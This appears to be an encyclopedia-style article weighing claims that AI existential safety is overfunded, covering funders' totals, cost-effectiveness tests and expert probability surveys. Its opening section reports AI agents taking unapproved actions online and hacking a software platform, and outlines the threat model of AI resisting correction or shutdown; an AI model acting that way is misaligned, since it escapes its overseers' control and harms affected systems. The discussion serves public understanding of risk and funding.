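# Arguments that AI existential safety is overfunded or overemphasized

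## What the claim says and who makes it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's control over its future. AI existential safety, "the field" for short, is the research, policy work and advocacy that aims to lower this risk. Critics say the field gets too much money, too much attention, or both. They agree on little else, and include computer scientists who study discrimination by software already in use, philosophers, investors and the president of the United States.

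Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that some authors on both sides of the debate use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential" for extinction. Philosophers such as Toby Ord also apply the word to an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia.

AI could lead to the catastrophe by two main routes. On the first, people misuse AI or have accidents with it. For example, a language model could guide a small group through making a pathogen. On the second, the AI system itself pursues goals that clash with human interests. Alignment work tries to prevent this by making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The argument for worrying about the second route has four steps. First, nobody can specify exactly what they want from a machine. Second, agents with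 very different goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources (the instrumental convergence thesis). Third, AI that improves AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-reinforcing growth in capability. Fourth, a system that had gone through one could successfully resist correction. The first route doesn't depend on any of these steps, so a grant to stop AI models from helping with bioweapons can make sense even if a critic is right to reject all of them.

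Much of the field's money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good per dollar or hour. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the field's largest philanthropic funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

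The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Such an estimate is called p(doom), and people often give one without a date or a definition. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed that their AI agents had taken unapproved actions online. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) recounts that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

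### Four complaints

"Too much" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The simplest complaint is about the absolute amount of money spent. In *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?*, a blogger who thinks dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks) is very unlikely within a decade proposes starting with "low millions". The money would pay academics to find out whether the danger exists. The blogger argues that if people in the 1890s had correctly feared that someone would one day detonate a city-destroying bomb by accident, they could have done almost nothing about it, because they did not know how the bomb would work. By the 1940s, engineers could do a great deal. If AGI is at the 1890s stage, waiting is rational because money spent now would achieve little.

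Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that safety methods may take longer to develop than the systems that need them, so there may be no spare time. The main disagreement is over whether AGI will resemble today's AI. If it will, researchers can study misbehaving agents now, and the 1890s are the wrong comparison.

A second complaint is that existential safety gets too much money and attention relative to work on the harm AI does now through discrimination, surveillance, fraud, labour exploitation and sexual deepfakes. In May 2023 hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction" from AI. The next day Sara Hooker, then head of the research non-profit Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that the number of people working on long-term risks was out of proportion to anyone's ability to estimate those risks. Mark Riedl of the Georgia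 Institute of Technology added that there is no limit to how much people can worry, but research funding is limited. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, made a related point in October 2025 on the podcast Into AI Safety. He said that the term "AI safety" ought to cover the militarisation of AI and the theft of data by foreign governments, but that advocates have concentrated the term, and the grants that follow it, on extinction. A funder could address this complaint by spending more on present harms, without cutting anything.

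Thorstad also compares AI safety with global health. He says effective altruists have moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, away from charities that save a life for about $5,000 and towards salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives the usual answer that global health and development has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), which announces a pledge to the charity evaluator from Coefficient Giving, offers recent support for Robinson's point. But these totals don't answer Thorstad's complaint, because the money spent on AI could be wasted even if it is a small share of the movement's giving.

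The remaining complaint is that existential safety takes up too much front-page coverage and too much of legislators' time, which would be a concern even if the field cost nothing. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the real counter-argument is about how the debate is framed rather than the probabilities involved. It says interviewers greet industry insiders with awe and put everyone else in what the linguist Emily Bender calls the "sceptics box". In the same essay Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that regulation built around a "future fantasy" loses sight of who holds power today. The Nation's example of a neglected harm is Lavender, an AI tool that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to draw up kill lists in Gaza. Lavender did what its operators wanted, so solving alignment would not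 have helped its victims. Examples like this cannot settle on their own whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, which is an empirical question.

### The test for one more dollar

Every one of these complaints sets one use of something scarce against another, so a single inequality fits them all. Another dollar for the field makes sense only if

(value of averting the catastrophe) × (reduction in its probability per extra dollar) > (good that dollar would do in its best alternative use).

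For complaints about attention, "hour" replaces "dollar". The left side is an expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The reduction must be counterfactual, meaning it is measured against what would have happened without the grant. If an AI company would have paid for the same research anyway, the donor's dollar produced no reduction, however good the research is.

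The inequality does not include the size of the risk, which only limits how much risk spending can remove. For example, suppose the 8 billion people now alive are at stake and a health charity saves one life per $5,000, or 200 lives per $1 million. To match the charity, $1 million for the field would have to cut the probability of extinction by one in 40 million.

Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, but every competent researcher already has funding, and a further $1 million cuts the risk by only one in 10 billion. That saves 0.8 lives in expectation, so the donor would do more good by buying malaria nets. Now suppose the risk is only 0.1 per cent, but nobody has funded some obvious precaution, and $1 million cuts the risk by one in 10 million. That saves 800 lives in expectation, four times as many as the malaria charity would save with the same money.

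The first world also shows the difference between average value and marginal value, which is the good that the next dollar does. Suppose the field had already spent $100 million there and reduced the risk from 15 per cent to 10. Each million dollars would have saved 4 million lives on average, but the next million would still save less than one life. Past successes do not establish marginal value, and neither do past failures. A critic who lists many wasted grants has not yet shown that the next grant would also be wasted.

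One more change to the numbers explains why longtermism is criticized so much. If we count a thousand future people for every person alive, the grant that saved 0.8 lives now saves about 800. The grant becomes cost-effective solely because the value term is larger, with no improvement in the research.

Economists have run a version of this test for whole societies. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives the condition

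s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where s is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With deliberately low values (η of 0.01, a 1 per cent risk, and 180 years of consumption, which corresponds to the $10 million that US agencies put on a life) the product is 1.8 per cent of GDP. In his fuller model the baseline answer is 15.8 per cent, with no weight at all on future generations. The answer is not always so high. With his other baseline values in place, the equation makes zero the best amount once the risk drops below roughly a quarter of 1 per cent.

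In the model used in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk of AI catastrophe, even at the very low probability that the AI scientist Yann LeCun assigns to it. The paper therefore calls present underinvestment "colossal".

These results are weaker evidence against the critics than they seem. *The Economics of p(doom)* compares a world with the risk to a world without it, so it measures what safety would be worth, not whether spending can achieve it. Jones does include the effect of spending, but his figure of 0.01 is a guess that he calls plausible and marks with a question mark. He also weighs safety against ordinary consumption, at $10 million per life. A donor who can save a life for $5,000 would need safety spending to save 2,000 times as many lives per dollar. Jones may well be right that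 governments should spend far more on safety, and Thorstad may well be right that a private donor should spend less.

### Who objects, and to which term

AI ethics researchers start from the people whom AI harms now. The best known of these researchers is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until a dispute in 2020 over her paper on the faults of large language models. *Superintelligenz oder Hype?* (t3n, 2026) reported that she and Bender were still warning against hype about superintelligence. This group mainly disputes the right side of the inequality, arguing that auditing hiring software or resisting mass surveillance does more good than AI safety donors suppose. People can make this argument without a view on how likely extinction is, although many who make it have one. Riedl, for instance, told VentureBeat that he had not yet seen evidence for existential risk that he found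 highly credible.

Some critics object on the basis of rights. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but reject any calculation in which enough imagined future people outweigh any violation of rights today. They also point out that a probability of AI catastrophe is a personal judgment, unlike the observed frequency of heads in coin flips. The objection about future people has a good answer, since Jones gives them no weight, and Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that, by standard cost-benefit analysis, governments should already be spending much more on preventing catastrophes. But this won't persuade someone who thinks dignity can't be traded against other benefits.

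Risk sceptics doubt that the catastrophe will happen, so they argue that safety spending has little risk to remove. If the risk is one in a million, eliminating it for $1 billion would save 8,000 lives in expectation, against 200,000 through the health charity in the toy example, and the sceptic's case holds however good the research is. If the risk is 1 per cent, eliminating it would save 80 million. A sceptic who accepts that figure needs a further argument that the spending does not work, which is the role of the blogger's story about the 1890s. Some sceptics decline to give a number. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" while warning against dismissing the fears. That undermines a confident estimate of zero as much as a confident estimate of 10 per cent.

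Critics of effective altruism dispute the value it places on shaping the future or criticize the people who handle the money. Thorstad accepts that the future matters but denies that shaping it outranks fighting poverty and disease. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported an older charge, that the movement prefers abstract mathematics to fixing structural problems. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* adds that the movement's reasoning gives the very rich a moral excuse for amassing wealth, though it grants that humbler adherents often fund worthy projects. According to Vox's *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force*, effective altruists themselves often complained in 2022 that they had too much money and too few effective causes to spend it on, which is a concern about the marginal value of more funding.

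Political and industry opponents care more about the regulation the field might bring than about its budget. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang want light rules or none. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax, and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir accused effective altruists of trying to wrest control of AI from ordinary Americans, as Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reported. In terms of the test, this group thinks the left side is negative: if advocacy delays useful technology or lets China overtake the United States, an extra dollar for it does harm. The position is coherent, but it needs estimates of both the risk and how much harm delay would do, and calling the risk a hoax provides neither. AI ethicists also say that extinction gets too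 much attention, but they want governments to hold AI companies to account for the harm they already do, while Sacks and Andreessen want governments to leave those companies alone.

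## How much money goes to the field

Published totals for global spending on AI existential safety range from about $500 million to $5.9 billion, mostly because the people who compile them include different things. Philanthropists disclose a good deal about their spending, government budgets mix safety with other work, and AI companies disclose very little about their internal spending.

### What funders have committed

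The best-documented money comes from Coefficient Giving. Its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone. These figures cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means recruiting and training people for the field. They exclude biosecurity, to which Coefficient committed $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 as of its September update. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts technical AI safety at $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million the year before. If the $157 million is part of the $351 million, as seems likely, technical research got less than half.

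The letter, dated March 2026, also warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year. Six months later, Coefficient expected it to nearly triple. Any total that includes projected giving can be too high or too low by similar amounts.

Commitments also differ from payments because a grant can be paid out over several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A count of commitments includes all $138 million immediately, but if the two organisations spend evenly, they will use about $58 million in the first year. Commitments exceed payments by the most when a funder is growing quickly. If every Coefficient grant were paid in equal halves over two years, the field would receive about $675 million from it in 2026,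 half of this year's $1 billion plus half of last year's $351 million.

Other philanthropists give much less, though several plan steep increases.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $29m | $30m |
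| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Smaller funds | about $20m | about $30m |
| Sum | about $500m | about $1.8bn |

The figures below the first row are rough. Longview's 2026 figure is double what it reported for the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice, because large donors give to smaller funds that then make their own grants. The definition of safety varies from row to row as well. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion in 2026 across four areas: life sciences, the economic impact of AI, support for communities and "AI resilience". The $250 million in the table is an estimate of the part relevant to safety, and even the resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models. The definition affects Coefficient's figure too. The relevant grants it lists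 publicly add up to about $400 million for 2025, not $351 million.

Government spending is harder to estimate. Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union all fund institutes or research programmes. Their combined budgets may have overtaken philanthropy around 2023, but philanthropy has since grown several-fold and may be larger again. Much of their work is not aimed at preventing extinction, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. In the United States, a bill that two members of Congress released as a discussion draft in June 2026 would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, but this proposed funding should not be counted as actual spending.

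The largest unknown is how much AI companies themselves spend on safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. (Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a model.) This spending is difficult to classify because alignment, for instance, is also part of what makes a model worth paying for. An estimate could include anything from only the work a company would not have done for commercial reasons to a large part of its research budget. Investors have put roughly another $268 million into safety start-ups, from which they expect a return.

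Philanthropists gave an estimated half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025 and committed perhaps $1.8 billion in 2026. Total spending on AI safety is higher by an unknown amount.

### The critics' totals

Critics most often cite totals from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies how people talk about technology and maps the organisations that warn of AI catastrophe. Her count for 2023 was roughly $500 million, and a later one reached $883 million. In a post on X that the bookmark collection *Test Information Space* reproduces, she wrote that both counts had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and that the true totals were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

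By November 2025, people were citing a figure of "more than $1 billion". Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks had used her research to argue that distrust of AI is manufactured. It also reported that she traced much of the money to a few donors: Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and funds Coefficient, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. A Russian-language article, Press.lv's *Кто платит за ИИ-панику в мире*, gives part of the breakdown, with about $780 million from Coefficient and $117 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances. The article garbles several names, so its figures may be unreliable.

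The figures are still plausible. Coefficient's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, and it has funded the field since 2015, so a cumulative $780 million is about what one would expect. Weiss-Blatt was right that more than $1 billion had gone into the field. But her total covers about a decade, so comparing it with an annual budget makes the field look several times richer than it was. Bankman-Fried's share also needs correcting, because grants from the charitable arm of his exchange, FTX, were clawed back after it collapsed, and the money that charities had to return did not pay for research or advocacy.

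In October 2026 an aggregator page attributed to Weiss-Blatt a new total of $2.879 billion, which combined past grants, projected commitments and transfers between affiliated bodies. That is plausible for such a sum, since the two columns of the table above already come to $2.3 billion. But it is not the amount spent, because projections may change, as Coefficient's did between March and September, and transfers inflate the total without adding resources. If a donor gives $10 million to an institute, which passes it to a sister foundation, which grants it to a laboratory, three organisations each report $10 million. Adding their reports gives $30 million, but the laboratory can hire only $10 million worth of researchers. Avoiding this requires counting the money at only one point in the chain, either the original donors or the final recipients.

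Totals of this type also undercount, because they track donors and leave out spending by governments and AI companies. A critic arguing that society as a whole spends too much on existential safety would need those figures too, and they could well be larger than the errors from double counting.

The highest figures come from a 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, an American conservative group. According to the New York Post's summary of the report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a network of donors around Coefficient "has already spent $5.9 billion" and has publicly pledged another $37.8 billion.

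The first of these figures is hard to reach without counting other causes. It is twice Weiss-Blatt's highest total, which already includes projections. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that includes global health and animal welfare. Even in 2025, when its AI giving doubled, AI safety made up about a third of the roughly $1 billion it gave. The New York Post's summary also includes a figure of $611 million, a tenth of the headline figure, for donations to political candidates, advocacy groups with undisclosed donors and AI safety organisations.

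The $37.8 billion has a clearer origin. Early in 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the value of pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. It applied Forbes's estimate that each founder owns about 1.8 per cent of the company to Anthropic's valuation at the time, $380 billion, and arrived at pledges of $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion together. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.) The two figures match to the decimal place, so Bull Moose almost certainly used this calculation or copied it from someone who had. But the founders have not promised the money to AI safety and could give it to any cause. The New York Post's article in effect describes it as money pledged to "doomerism", which is a guess about where the founders will donate.

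### Does the ratio to AI investment matter?

Defenders of the field usually respond by comparing these totals with the larger sums that companies spend on AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled and Tom's Hardware reported, and most of the growth in that spending is for AI. The $1.8 billion for safety is about 1/400 of that $725 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the company's filing for its stock-market listing that Anthropic alone has roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, spread over several years.

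The comparison works as a reply to the picture of a lavishly funded lobby facing a struggling industry. It is much weaker evidence that the field needs more money, partly because the two figures measure different things. The $725 billion buys buildings and chips that will last for years and also run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services. The $1.8 billion pays mostly for people and excludes safety work inside the same companies.

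Even a perfectly measured ratio of capability spending to safety spending wouldn't show whether a donor should give more to safety. A hotel may cost $100 million to build and $50,000 to fit with smoke alarms, but that ratio of 2,000 to 1 doesn't mean it needs more alarms. That depends on whether another alarm would save anyone. Similarly, the case for giving another dollar to safety depends on what that dollar would achieve, not on capability spending. If the price of chips doubled, capital spending might rise by hundreds of billions of dollars and the ratio would look far worse, without any change in the danger or in what researchers could do about it.

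Capability spending can still matter indirectly. It may raise the risk by bringing dangerous systems closer, and it makes safety work more expensive because safety researchers need the same chips and people. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries, and according to its CEO's letter, people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies. A dollar of safety funding therefore buys less than it did a few years ago. This weakens any argument that the field must be overfunded because its budget has tripled, but it doesn't show that the next grant is a good one, since higher prices also reduce what that grant can buy.

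The field's current spending affects the test more directly. Jones's η measures the effect of a 1 per cent rise in safety spending, and that rise costs more when the field already spends more. His deliberately low values are an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent. With those values, and assuming that one year's spending buys the whole reduction, a 1 per cent rise lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million and saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the field spends $1.8 billion a year, the rise costs $18 million and saves about 440 lives per $1 million, compared with 200 for the health charity in the earlier example. If the field spent $5.9 billion a year, the rise would save about 140 lives per $1 million, fewer than the charity. The two are equal at $4 billion a year.

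That threshold depends on a guess for η. If η is ten times smaller, the threshold drops to $400 million, which philanthropic spending alone passed in 2025. If η is ten times larger, it rises to $40 billion. The missing company figures still matter, because a donor who accepts Jones's low values and cares only about people alive today should already prefer malaria nets if AI companies spend more than about $2 billion a year on work that really lowers the risk of extinction, but not if most of their safety work just makes better products.

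### The money expected from Anthropic

Funding may grow many times larger. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and KSL valued the founders' promised 80 per cent at $112 billion. That is about three times Transformer's figure from earlier in the year. The increase came from the share price, not a larger pledge, and a fall in the price could reverse it just as fast.

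The founders' pledges are only part of the total. Anthropic is also placing 5 per cent of its shares in a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' donations of shares, at three to one for those who joined early. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that the fund is worth about $80 billion, employees' pledges $23 billion and the company's matching shares $53 billion. Anthropic told reporters that about 20 per cent of its shares will go to the "public good", according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Those shares would be worth $300 billion at the listing price.

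Very little of this money has a stated use. Anthropic gives the effect of AI on jobs as an example of what its fund could address, and mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. The company will keep funding safety research from its own budget. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted that the company had not disclosed how it would govern the fund, who could receive money or when. Counts of safety funding should therefore not include the $80 billion for now.

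The employees' money is more likely to reach the field. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that most of it would go to organisations connected with effective altruism and AI safety research. But effective altruists also give to global health and animal welfare, and charities in both areas are preparing for donations. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose writings influence many of these donors, told the Associated Press that he saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to act on extreme poverty.

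Timing is uncertain too. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then put them into donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants later, so charities may receive the money years after the employee donates. The founders' promises are also not legally binding.

Wider forecasts have the same weakness. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the projection covers all causes and depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic going public. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, so it will have a large say in where such money goes.

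A small share of these fortunes would be enough to change whether the field is overfunded. If the founders gave a tenth of their $112 billion to existential safety over ten years, the field would gain $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. If they gave half, it would gain $5.6 billion a year, and philanthropy alone would pass $4 billion, the point at which, on Jones's low values, the next dollar does more good spent on malaria nets.

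## Where the probability estimates come from and why critics call them inflated

The $4 billion threshold assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and it changes in proportion to that risk. Showing that the usual estimates are ten times too high would therefore establish much of the case that the field has too much money. The estimates vary widely enough for such an error to be possible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

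Many people who state a p(doom) think about what could happen and pick a number that feels right. Researchers who want more rigorous estimates survey large groups of experts, run forecasting tournaments, or break the argument for catastrophe into premises and multiply their probabilities.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known survey four times since 2016. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals to take part. In 2016 and 2022 it asked how likely the long-run effect of advanced AI was to be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a median answer of 5 per cent in both years. The 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked roughly half of them how likely AI was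 to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median was again 5 per cent.

In September 2026 AI Impacts published a fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the median had doubled to 10 per cent. According to a Hungarian article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The mean answer was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave them at least 25 per cent. The researchers answered in December 2024, so the agent incidents of 2026 could not have influenced their answers.

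The mean is higher than the median because a few people give very high answers. Suppose five researchers say 0, 1, 5, 20 and 60 per cent. The median is 5 and the mean is 17.2, with the most worried researcher contributing 12 points of the mean. A donor who trusts all five equally should use the mean, because the expected number of deaths depends on the average probability. But a few careless or extreme answers can distort the mean more than the median.

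Critics question whether the people who respond to the surveys are representative. The response rate was about 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in the latest round. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey, and would have given lower answers if they had. At the extreme, if everyone who didn't answer the question in the latest round had said zero, the mean for all 19,874 addresses would be about 1.4 per cent. That is far below 18 per cent, but still above the 1 per cent that Jones used as a deliberately low value. The median would be zero, so the objection is stronger for critics who prefer medians. The bias could also run the other way, because AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names.

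Wording matters too. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents about extinction or disempowerment from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median answer was 10 per cent. That is twice the median for the question about AI advances in general, which includes loss of control. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but a narrower danger should not get a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that four wordings of the question gave similar answers. The latest round supports this, since the mean hardly changes (18.2 per cent against 18.3) when AI Impacts pools three versions.

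Researchers' answers about dates are much less stable. In the latest round, they gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their answer for when machines could take over every occupation was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, yet the answers are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. These results make it hard to defend the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, but they don't show that the true figure is one in a million.

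Newspaper reports make the results even less precise. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalled that, after the 2023 round, headlines said researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covers futures in which people survive but are left powerless, so the chance of extinction alone must be lower, and the answers don't show by how much.

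Most researchers do not rank extinction as their main worry. In the latest round, 83 per cent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. These results support critics who say that the field gets too much attention compared with other problems. They do not conflict with the 10 per cent median, because researchers can worry more about deepfakes and still think a much worse event has a one-in-ten chance. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent wanted more AI safety research.

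Field's own survey helps to explain why experts disagree. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements rather than asking for probabilities. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is reasonable because a risk can be overstated and still deserve researchers' concern.

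Field found that respondents fell into two groups. One sees AI as a tool that its users can switch off, and the other expects advanced AI to act as an agent that may resist. The first group knew less about the safety literature. For example, 41 per cent of respondents who knew little about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15 per cent of those who knew it well. Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

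That inference is shaky. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety, and Field recruited most of his safety researchers from the fellowship that funded his study. When he gave respondents short texts about AI risk, their views barely changed. Sceptics are also not quite as uninformed as his abstract implies. It says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

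The effect of selection is easiest to see in groups that formed around the subject. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of the field, published 59 attendees' estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The question didn't mention AI, so the estimates cover all causes. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos promoting those ideas and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about these questions long before the summit.

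Before a public event at Harvard, researchers asked the audience a version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, the wording of the question differed slightly, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. Neither 25 nor 50 per cent represents the judgment of experts in general.

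Critics of the field's budget could also cite a result from the summit survey. Attendees leaned slightly towards giving fewer resources to the risk of takeover by misaligned AI (an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2) and strongly towards giving more to the risk that people use AI to seize power (+0.78). Nearly all of the lean against work on misaligned AI came from attendees who expected human-level AI to arrive later. People can evidently have a high p(doom) without wanting more money for every part of the field.

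### Forecasting tournaments

Critics who distrust AI researchers' estimates often prefer those of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts alone, then tried to persuade one another in team discussions. The superforecasters' median estimates, as quoted in The Irish Times, were 0.38 per cent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 2.1 per cent for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction at about 3 per cent, eight times as high, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

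Individual forecasts varied much more widely than the medians. Seven people put the risk of extinction by AI at exactly zero. Excluding those seven, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

There is good reason to give the superforecasters' estimates extra weight, since they have beaten other people on hundreds of questions with known answers and their jobs don't depend on AI being dangerous or safe. But they earned that record on events a few months or years away, far sooner than 2100. Very small probabilities are also hard to check over any period. If someone rates events at 0.38 per cent, we would need about 260 such questions just to expect one of the events to occur.

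The tournament's forecasters have a poor record on AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared their short-range forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its newer panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

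How much this should raise the 0.38 per cent depends on how a forecaster arrived at it. One forecaster may have put the chance of sufficiently powerful AI by 2100 at 10 per cent, and the chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived at 3.8 per cent. If the first number should have been 60 per cent, the estimate rises to 2.3 per cent. Another may already have given powerful AI an 80 per cent chance but thought it very unlikely to cause extinction. Even certainty that powerful AI was coming would raise that forecaster's estimate only to about 0.48 per cent. So the forecasters' mistakes about the speed of progress are evidence against some low estimates, but they don't refute a sceptic who expects powerful AI and thinks people will survive it.

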